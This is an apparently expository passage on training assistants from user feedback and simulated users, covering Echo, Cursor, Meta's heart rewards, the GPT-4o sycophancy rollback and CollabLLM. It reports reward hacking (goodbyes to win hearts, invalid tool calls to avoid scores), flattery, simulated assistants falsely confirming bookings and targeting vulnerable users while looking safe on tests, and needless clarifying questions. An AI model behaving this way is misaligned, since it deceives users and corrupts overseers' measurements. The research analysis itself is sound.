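Programmers have to fix a bad code suggestion or live with it, so the code they finally leave in place is unusually informative. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained on it at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day used a code-completion tool called CodeBuddy. Their pipeline has five steps:

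1. When the tool is about to suggest something, record the code before and after the cursor.
2. Wait while the user works between those two passages, whether they accept the suggestion, edit it or type something else.
3. When the user moves to another file or changes either passage, take whatever now stands between them as the final text.
4. Have a language model cut this text down to what the user needed at the time of the request, such as one line, without changing its logic.
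5. Have a model discard faulty or unsafe code, then adjust the mixture of examples. In the main dataset, one example in eleven was empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

The training is SFT on the final text:

loss = −Σ_t log P(token t of the final text | code before, code after, earlier tokens)

The suggestion that the user changed doesn't appear in this loss, so the model isn't shown what to avoid.

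Using 50,000 such examples and a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the team raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The baseline was a model trained on ordinary data. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the team kept improving the pipeline throughout, so other changes may have contributed. In a second deployment, to users outside the company, the share rose similarly, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

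The acceptance rate can also rise because a model makes fewer or shorter suggestions. At Tencent it rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code that came from the model rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The pipeline encourages both fewer and shorter suggestions, which probably explains part of the increase in the acceptance rate.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, deliberately trained its completion model to hold back. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

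0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only if p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

The model influences the text that users keep. If a programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion, it becomes a training target for the next version. Dong and colleagues also warn that the final code may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround. In the workshop conversation, the budget that the user finally keeps would also be a flawed target because it includes the 12 colleagues, whom the assistant didn't know about at turn 2.

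### Training on a reaction button

Giving a heart takes the user one tap, which is less work than keeping text. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from its Meta AI assistant would receive a heart. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still use the product in the second week.

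Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a different weight in each version. It tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
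| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is only just significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction says the method maintained them.

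The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

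Repeating the loop could make this much worse. Suppose a team repeatedly retrains its model to imitate the replies that users liked, and users always like replies with a goodbye twice as often as other replies. The odds of a goodbye then double each round. Starting from 0.72%, goodbyes reach 5.5% of replies after three rounds and 48% after seven. Other rewards would slow this growth, and users would presumably get tired of the goodbyes.

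The same reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta suggests using this score, alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety, to block releases that would please users less. The other checks are essential because the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The score may also predict reactions less reliably once a team trains on it.

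### Four biases in users' ratings

A later Meta team decided against using such predictions directly in RL. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and found four biases:

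- Ratings come late. Since clarifying questions rarely get the credit, the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Ratings cluster around polite endings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up when the conversation closes with thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can score well by recognising the use without judging the reply.
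- Mood carries over from earlier turns. The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest reply.

The first two would work against the workshop team, which wants its assistant to ask for the headcount and object to an impossible budget. The prediction of whether users continue is no better for a joint task. It counts any new message within ten minutes as continuing, so the workshop user's complaint at turn 6 would count in favour of the €3,100 total.

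The project's twelfth version showed what over-optimising looks like. According to a reward model based on user traffic, its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On traffic from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. (Elsewhere the paper puts the limit at 70%.)

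After this failure, the team used its predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for ranking replies. It generated several replies to a prompt, ranked them, and used the best for SFT. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, so the overall process worked, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the user signals.

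Ranking is not safe in itself. The version of Meta AI that kept saying goodbye was also trained by repeatedly picking the best of four replies. The risk depends on how much weight the rating has and how many times the selection is repeated.

Fixing the reward model may not be enough either, because a model also copies the style of the conversation so far. CharacterFlywheel removed all emojis from the reward model's input, yet the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Earlier versions of the model had written part of the conversations used as training prompts, so the new version picked up their emoji use. The team now cleans the prompts as well.

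### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

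OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

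The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and users in a small A/B test liked the combined model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training.

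OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025, the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

Sycophancy can come from SFT as well as from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from fixed datasets, so the study doesn't rule out that the live ratings used for GPT-4o made it more sycophantic. But it means a team can't prevent sycophancy just by ignoring ratings and should check its SFT examples too.

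*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a way to keep preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. Of the models that meet this limit, the method selects the one closest to what ordinary preference training would produce. This is a sensible target, but a team first needs a reliable way to measure sycophancy.

### Simulated users who reward deception

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced much worse behaviour in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the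 assistant was telling them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a second task, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging the habit, it learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving the others proper advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

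These experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit such feedback during training, but they don't measure how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic. A milder form of the problem later appeared in a real product with the GPT-4o update, though there was no evidence that the model had targeted particular people.

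Harm to a small group would be hard to see in a live test. Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain, could severely undermine a user's judgment. Users tend to like these conversations at the time. A test with 6,000 conversations per model, the number the workshop team needed earlier, would include about six of them per model at the higher rate and probably none at the lower. The team therefore needs separate test conversations for users who might be easy to mislead, and it should compare the model's advice to them with its advice to others.

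### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a fixed set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

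The main reason for this speed is that RL works best on replies from the model it is updating. After an update, the old replies show what a previous version did and how people reacted to it. CharacterFlywheel found the same with less frequent updates. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of earlier versions', increased how much people engaged by 10.6%. Its reward models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on the last batch of that data, but only 56–58% of the time on batches from the next three months, where guessing would give 50%.

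In Cursor's A/B tests, edits from the new version of Composer stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

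Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product because users who need to get things done won't tolerate it. Their argument is convincing for code that doesn't run, but much less so for flattery, which ChatGPT's testers liked. Cursor discovered even the needless questions through its own monitoring.

Ratings would discourage the workshop assistant from asking useful questions, but a reward like Composer's could lead it to ask needless ones. After every release, the team should therefore measure how often the assistant guesses without asking and how often it asks needless questions.

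### Choosing signals, a schedule and a stopping rule

The experience of these products suggests the following uses for each signal.

| Signal | Use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breakdown with a known better reply | Train on it | A false report gets through the checks |
| Text or code that the user finally kept | Train on it after filtering | It includes workarounds and the model's own mistakes |
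| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Use it in RL, with a cost for unwanted suggestions | The model avoids difficult suggestions |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Rank replies that have passed other checks, and compare models | The model learns flattery and goodbyes |
| Thumbs-down | Find conversations to review | The rating blames the wrong turn |
| Whether the user writes again | Monitor only | A complaint counts as success |
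| Whether the user returns next week | Monitor only | Many things besides the model affect it |

The slowest check that can block a release should set the retraining schedule. Cursor can retrain within hours because it usually learns within an hour how a user reacted to an edit. If the workshop product has 1,000 conversations a day, a live test that needs 12,000 conversations takes 12 days, and users can't say how their event went until it is over. Retraining once a month would be reasonable. Weekly retraining would mean building each version on one that the team hasn't finished testing.

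Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a slow decline. If each of 20 releases makes the assistant 0.5% worse, no single test is likely to show it, but the total loss is almost 10%. The team can keep a small random group of users on an older version for several months and compare outcomes, provided the older version has no known safety problem.

The team should stop a release, and retrain only after finding the cause, if any of these happens:

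- The reward rises but an independent measure falls, as with CharacterFlywheel's twelfth version.
- A habit such as goodbyes, emojis or questions becomes much more common without a good reason.
- The model fails a case from the permanent test set that the previous version passed.
- Experienced testers object to its behaviour, even if they can't yet put a number on the problem.

If users already have the new version, the team should restore the old one, so it needs to keep the old one ready to run. It should also set aside the ratings users gave the withdrawn version, so that thumbs-up for flattery don't go into the next round of training.

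The loop can also stop because it has succeeded. As failures become rarer, each correction takes more work to find. Once confirmed breakdowns have stopped falling over several releases, another round of training mostly adds risk. The team can keep reviewing reports and wait to retrain until a new kind of failure appears.

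## Training with simulated users

A team that learns only from reports can't find a failure until real people run into it. With a user simulator, it can look for failures before anyone outside the team uses the model. Williams and colleagues, for instance, trained an assistant that faked ticket bookings, but the travellers were all simulated.

Simulated conversations are also cheap. Wu and colleagues paid people $10 for each conversation in a study of CollabLLM, their training method. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on 256 simulated conversations per update for up to 300 updates, or up to 76,800 conversations. At $10 each, that many would have cost $768,000. Researchers can also rerun a simulator from turn 2 of the workshop budget conversation with a different reply, whereas a real user would remember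 the first one.

### How CollabLLM looks ahead

CollabLLM uses this ability to repeat a conversation. It judges a reply by what happens afterwards:

1. Take a conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the assistant write several replies.
2. Continue the conversation from each reply with a simulated user, for up to two more turns. Do this three times per reply, because the simulator's responses vary.
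3. Score each continued conversation.
4. Average the scores for each reply, and train the model towards the replies with the best averages.

The average is called the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R*(h + m + f | g) ]

- m is the reply being judged.
- h is the conversation before it, including the user's latest message.
- g is the user's goal.
- f is one possible continuation, and E_f is the average over continuations.
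- R* is the score for the whole conversation.

Wu and colleagues approximate R* with three terms:

R*(t | g) ≈ S(final answer in t, reference answer for g) − min(λ × tokens in t, 1) + J(t)

S measures success at the task, such as whether a maths answer is right. The second term penalises long conversations by up to one point. For code and maths, the penalty per token (λ) was 0.0005, so the penalty reached its maximum at 2,000 tokens. J is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the assistant was.

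For turn 2 of the workshop budget, the reference answer would be the €1,190 plan: €360 for catering, €250 for a room, €180 for materials and €400 for the trainer. S is the share of these four items that the assistant has right when the simulation stops two turns later. In this invented example, the question about numbers always leads to the correct catering price. In one of the three continuations that follow the question, the user also mentions her limit and the assistant finds the €250 room.

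| | "Catering comes to €1,200." | "How many people are coming?" |
|---|---|---|
| Task score in the three continuations | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Average task score | 0 | 0.33 |
| Length penalty | −0.20 (400 tokens) | −0.15 (300 tokens) |
| Judge's score for engagement | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Training would therefore favour asking the question. But the simulation stops at turn 4, before the assistant presents the total or anyone complains. The reward reflects the mistake only because the scorer has the correct budget for comparison. Without that budget, the team would have to simulate more turns to catch the mistake.

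The judge's score accounts for half of the question's lead. The judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model could also raise its score by asking more questions than it needs to.

### What CollabLLM achieved

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user, instructing it to start with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". They trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task. The table shows the version trained with online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new replies to compare as it learns.

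| Test with simulated users | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement on documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative. In absolute terms, training added 2 to 4 points over telling the model to ask questions. Engagement rose much more, but it was part of the training reward.

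One of the coding conversations closely resembles the workshop budget. The simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model also put everything in lower case and deleted common words without being asked. The user later objected, but the final code was still wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its code passed every test. A judge that scored only each reply's immediate helpfulness rated the guess higher, but the multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the questions.

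The model also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On questions about short stories, a task it hadn't trained on, it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the baseline, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They rated 56.9% of the documents written with the trained model "very good", compared with 39.3% of those written with the untrained model. One participant said the trained model made them "think of things you never thought of", and another complained of having to repeat information.

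This is evidence that training with a simulator can help people. However, participants were made to behave a little like the simulator. They first wrote notes on their topic, then were told to share them gradually instead of pasting them all in at once. This favors an assistant that asks questions. A user who normally puts everything in the first message might have gained less.

### How simulated users differ from people

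The realism gap is the difference between how simulated and real users behave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures it on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and shop customers by using tools and following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulators play that role on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

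They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information users give at a time, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares users' ratings of the agent. Each behavioural measure is scored as

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

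For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48.

| Share of user messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The exact size of this difference means little, because the index gives six very different things equal weight and relies partly on word lists. The people were also playing customers rather than seeking their own refunds. But the individual differences, such as the near absence of short messages, are too large to attribute to the scoring.

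A simulator could also match real users on average but lack their variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared populations of real and simulated users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave feedback and supplied background. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

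If P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, two sums over the clusters show what is wrong:

- behaviour the simulator misses: Σ P(c) × log[P(c) / Q(c)]
- behaviour it invents: Σ Q(c) × log[Q(c) / P(c)]

A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, covers both faults and is 0 when the populations match.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
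| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| A random mix of the two | 0.226 | 0.459 |

When simulating users on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, commanding users and added unrealistic ones who greeted the assistant, thanked it and said goodbye. Mixing it with GPT-5.4 improved the match to real users because the two models behave somewhat differently. But the mix closed only about 9% of the gap in coding and less than 2% in writing, where closing the whole gap would mean matching real users as closely as other real users do. Mixing two simulators that behaved alike, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a worse match than Gemma alone.

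Better instructions don't reliably fix the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviours became more realistic but others became less realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Telling it to be brief changed the length, but a classifier could still easily distinguish its sessions from real ones.

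### The effect on an assistant's score

An assistant's measured success rate can depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that changed its simulator between two versions of its assistant could mistake the 9-point difference for progress.

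The researchers also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks where the agent failed in all five runs with a simulated user to tasks where it always succeeded, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the rates at particular levels differed more. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

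Part of the first difference is probably due to chance. An agent that can do a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks weren't that hard. This effect can't explain why people did so much worse on the tasks of medium difficulty.

One simulated customer is also used to represent very different people. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A team that tests only with simulated users would not see that its assistant works less well for one group.

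In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated users also tend to rate the agent more generously. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings than people did for seeming human and for whether they would use it again. An engagement score like CollabLLM's J may have the same bias.

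### Whether simulated users become frustrated

A simulated user may respond realistically to a helpful assistant but unrealistically to a bad one. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They had 897 people shop for clothes with a recommender and randomly assigned about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad version, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. The 4,146 conversations include participants' reports of how they felt at each turn. Reported frustration was 0.16 with the bad recommender and 0.06 with the good one, while satisfaction was 0.23 and 0.38, respectively.

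The researchers then tried three simulators. The first had only instructions, including one to leave if it became too annoyed. The second saw three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. For the main test, the second and third drew only on conversations with the good recommender. With the bad one, they still showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The simulator with only instructions stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary for Google's research blog, also titled *ConvApparel*.

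Even the two better simulators were far from convincing. A classifier trained to recognise human conversations gave all three simulators an average score of 0.004 out of 1. The frustration result also depends on a language model's ratings of the text. On the real conversations, those ratings matched people's own reports only weakly, and human observers did no better. The test can therefore show whether a simulator sounds frustrated when people would, but it misses frustration that people keep to themselves.

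### What a cooperative simulator leaves out

The workshop breakdown requires a user who omits two facts, doesn't notice the false assumption and complains four turns later. Simulated users tend to behave differently at each of these steps.

Simulated users say too much at the start. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), real users covered 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two models instructed to act as users covered 70–77%. If a simulated user planning a workshop gives the headcount in the first message, the breakdown that a missing headcount would have caused doesn't happen.

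Simulated users can also have too much information. CollabLLM's simulator had access to the finished document that the user was supposed to want. With the €1,190 budget available, a cooperative simulated user would point out at turn 3 that €1,200 for catering was wrong. If the assistant then got the same items right as it would have by asking, guessing would also earn an average task score of 0.33, and its reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.43. Asking would still earn more, at 0.88, but nearly all of the remaining difference would come from the judge scoring it higher for engagement. The model would learn to ask because questions score well, and would learn very little about when a missing fact matters.

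Conversations with simulated users fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. User and agent were both at fault, as with the workshop budget, in 2.2% of the simulated failures and 11.1% of those with people.

Finally, simulated users react mildly when the agent fails. In the τ-bench study, people said things like "This is ridiculous", whereas simulators more often politely tried another approach. An assistant trained only on simulated users gets little practice with the angry, vague or mistaken complaints common in real logs, and may take continued politeness as a sign that the conversation is going well.

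Simulated users can still object. On coding tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was quite good at reproducing users who rejected solutions or pointed out errors. A developer can also build a particular difficulty into the simulator, but only if they already know about it. Laban and colleagues did this by letting their simulator reveal only one piece of the task per turn.

### The case for simulators

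Defenders of simulation reply that simulators are improving quickly. Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the user's requirements, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the task, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2% of conversations from UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained on real users' messages, were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. The rate was 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that was only instructed to act as a user. Long joint tasks are still difficult to simulate. With seven separate requirements, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13%, while the rate for real conversations stayed at 82%.

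A simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every way to be useful for training. CollabLLM's gains carried over to real people, and newer studies suggest the same. M R and colleagues hid up to 15 details of an image description from an assistant and rewarded it for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With the same number of questions, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Training made no significant difference when the assistant wasn't allowed to ask questions, so the gain came from better questions. In a preregistered study, 76 people then used both versions to recreate pictures. With the trained version, they got closer to the original while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

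*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that finds and handles objects and was also trained with a simulated user. The agent completed 29 of 50 tasks with the simulator and 27 with a person, even though the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's averaged 30.2. The extra failures occurred mainly when a short reply didn't make clear which object the person meant.

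In all three studies, though, the user mainly supplied information when the assistant asked for it, which a cooperative simulator can do well enough. The studies provide less evidence about learning from users who notice a problem late, blame it on the wrong turn in the conversation, or give up. None measured whether reported breakdowns became rarer.

More realistic simulated users may not always train better assistants. M R and colleagues also trained a version of their assistant on impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. When both versions were tested with impatient simulated users, the one trained on patient users recovered slightly more details, 69.1% against 65.9%. This test is narrow because the impatient users only stopped early and never became irritated or answered carelessly. Meshi and colleagues consider it an open question how realistic a simulator must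 be to train a good assistant, and answering it requires training assistants with different simulators and then testing them with people.

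## Choosing between real reports and simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different user simulators and then had people compare the results. They changed only the simulator, keeping the same small starting model (Qwen2.5-3B), judges, scoring and training method. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison so far, although none of the assistants learned from breakdown reports.

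### What the choice of simulator changed

The team built four simulators from one model with 14 billion parameters:

- **Role-play:** the model acts as a user and writes every message.
- **Role-play with real openings:** the first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the same, plus a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
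- **Fine-tuned:** the first message again comes from a WildChat user, and the model has trained on what WildChat users wrote.

The assistant talked to its simulator for up to five turns. Two LLM judges with access to the user's goal then scored the conversation. Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. They tried only the untrained assistant and the ones trained with the first and last simulators. The team compared all the assistants on WildBench, where judges check each reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

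| Trained with | Win rate over untrained, people | Win rate over untrained, WildBench | Requirements met, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real openings | Not tried | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, personas | Not tried | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Logged conversations, no simulator | Not tried | 67.9% | 61.0% |

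People showed no clear preference between the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator and the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one, and chose it over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. Those who didn't choose it sometimes found its responses too long or too literary.

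In the human trial, the fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, while the other simulator did not. On WildBench, real openings account for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between them. The remaining 4.9 points are a fairer estimate of what fine-tuning added, but no human trial has tested that comparison.

The 50.6% is also hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which gave its simulator almost the same instructions and produced an assistant that did help people write. CollabLLM trained a larger model on documents that each had a reference text, whereas Suh and colleagues used all kinds of WildChat requests with only a summary of the goal. Role-play may therefore be good enough for a narrow task with a known right answer.

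Using a larger model did not make role-play more useful. When newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters played the personas, the assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, neither significantly different from 57.7%. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the increase from 14 to 32 billion was significant.

The fine-tuned simulator's lead over role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. The difference was not significant in maths or coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

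A second group, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), found a much smaller effect in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, using simulators with 4 billion. All of their simulated conversations began with a real message. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning the simulator therefore added only 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 11.

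The last row of the table weakens the case for simulation in general, because a method without a simulator did as well on WildBench as the best simulator of the same size. Suh and colleagues cut logged conversations at each user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and scored it with the same judges. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for one reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on logs. A team that has logs should try the simpler method first, then see whether a simulator improves the assistant enough to justify the extra work.

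### The comparison that is missing

All of these assistants learned from LLM judges' scores. The logs supplied realistic conversations, but nobody checked the complaints in them or traced any to the reply that caused it. No published study seems to compare training language-model assistants on breakdown reports with training them on simulated users at equal cost.

Comparing real reports and simulated users at equal cost matters because the same money buys very different amounts of data. One of Suh and colleagues' training runs took about 600 GPU-hours and produced around 100,000 simulated conversations. Fine-tuning the simulator took another 120 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $1,440, or about 1.4 cents per conversation. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes per report, the same $1,440 pays for checking 288 reports. If half of those prove accurate, the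 team has 144 confirmed breakdowns. Nobody knows whether the simulated conversations or the confirmed reports would do more to reduce breakdowns.

An experiment to settle it could run as follows:

1. Take one assistant that already has users, and fix a budget that covers staff, computing and payments to participants.
2. Spend the budget in four separate ways: on checked reports, on a role-playing simulator, on a fine-tuned simulator, and half on reports and half on the fine-tuned simulator.
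3. Add a control that spends it on better replies to random requests, since any extra training may help.
4. Give each resulting model to a random group of users.
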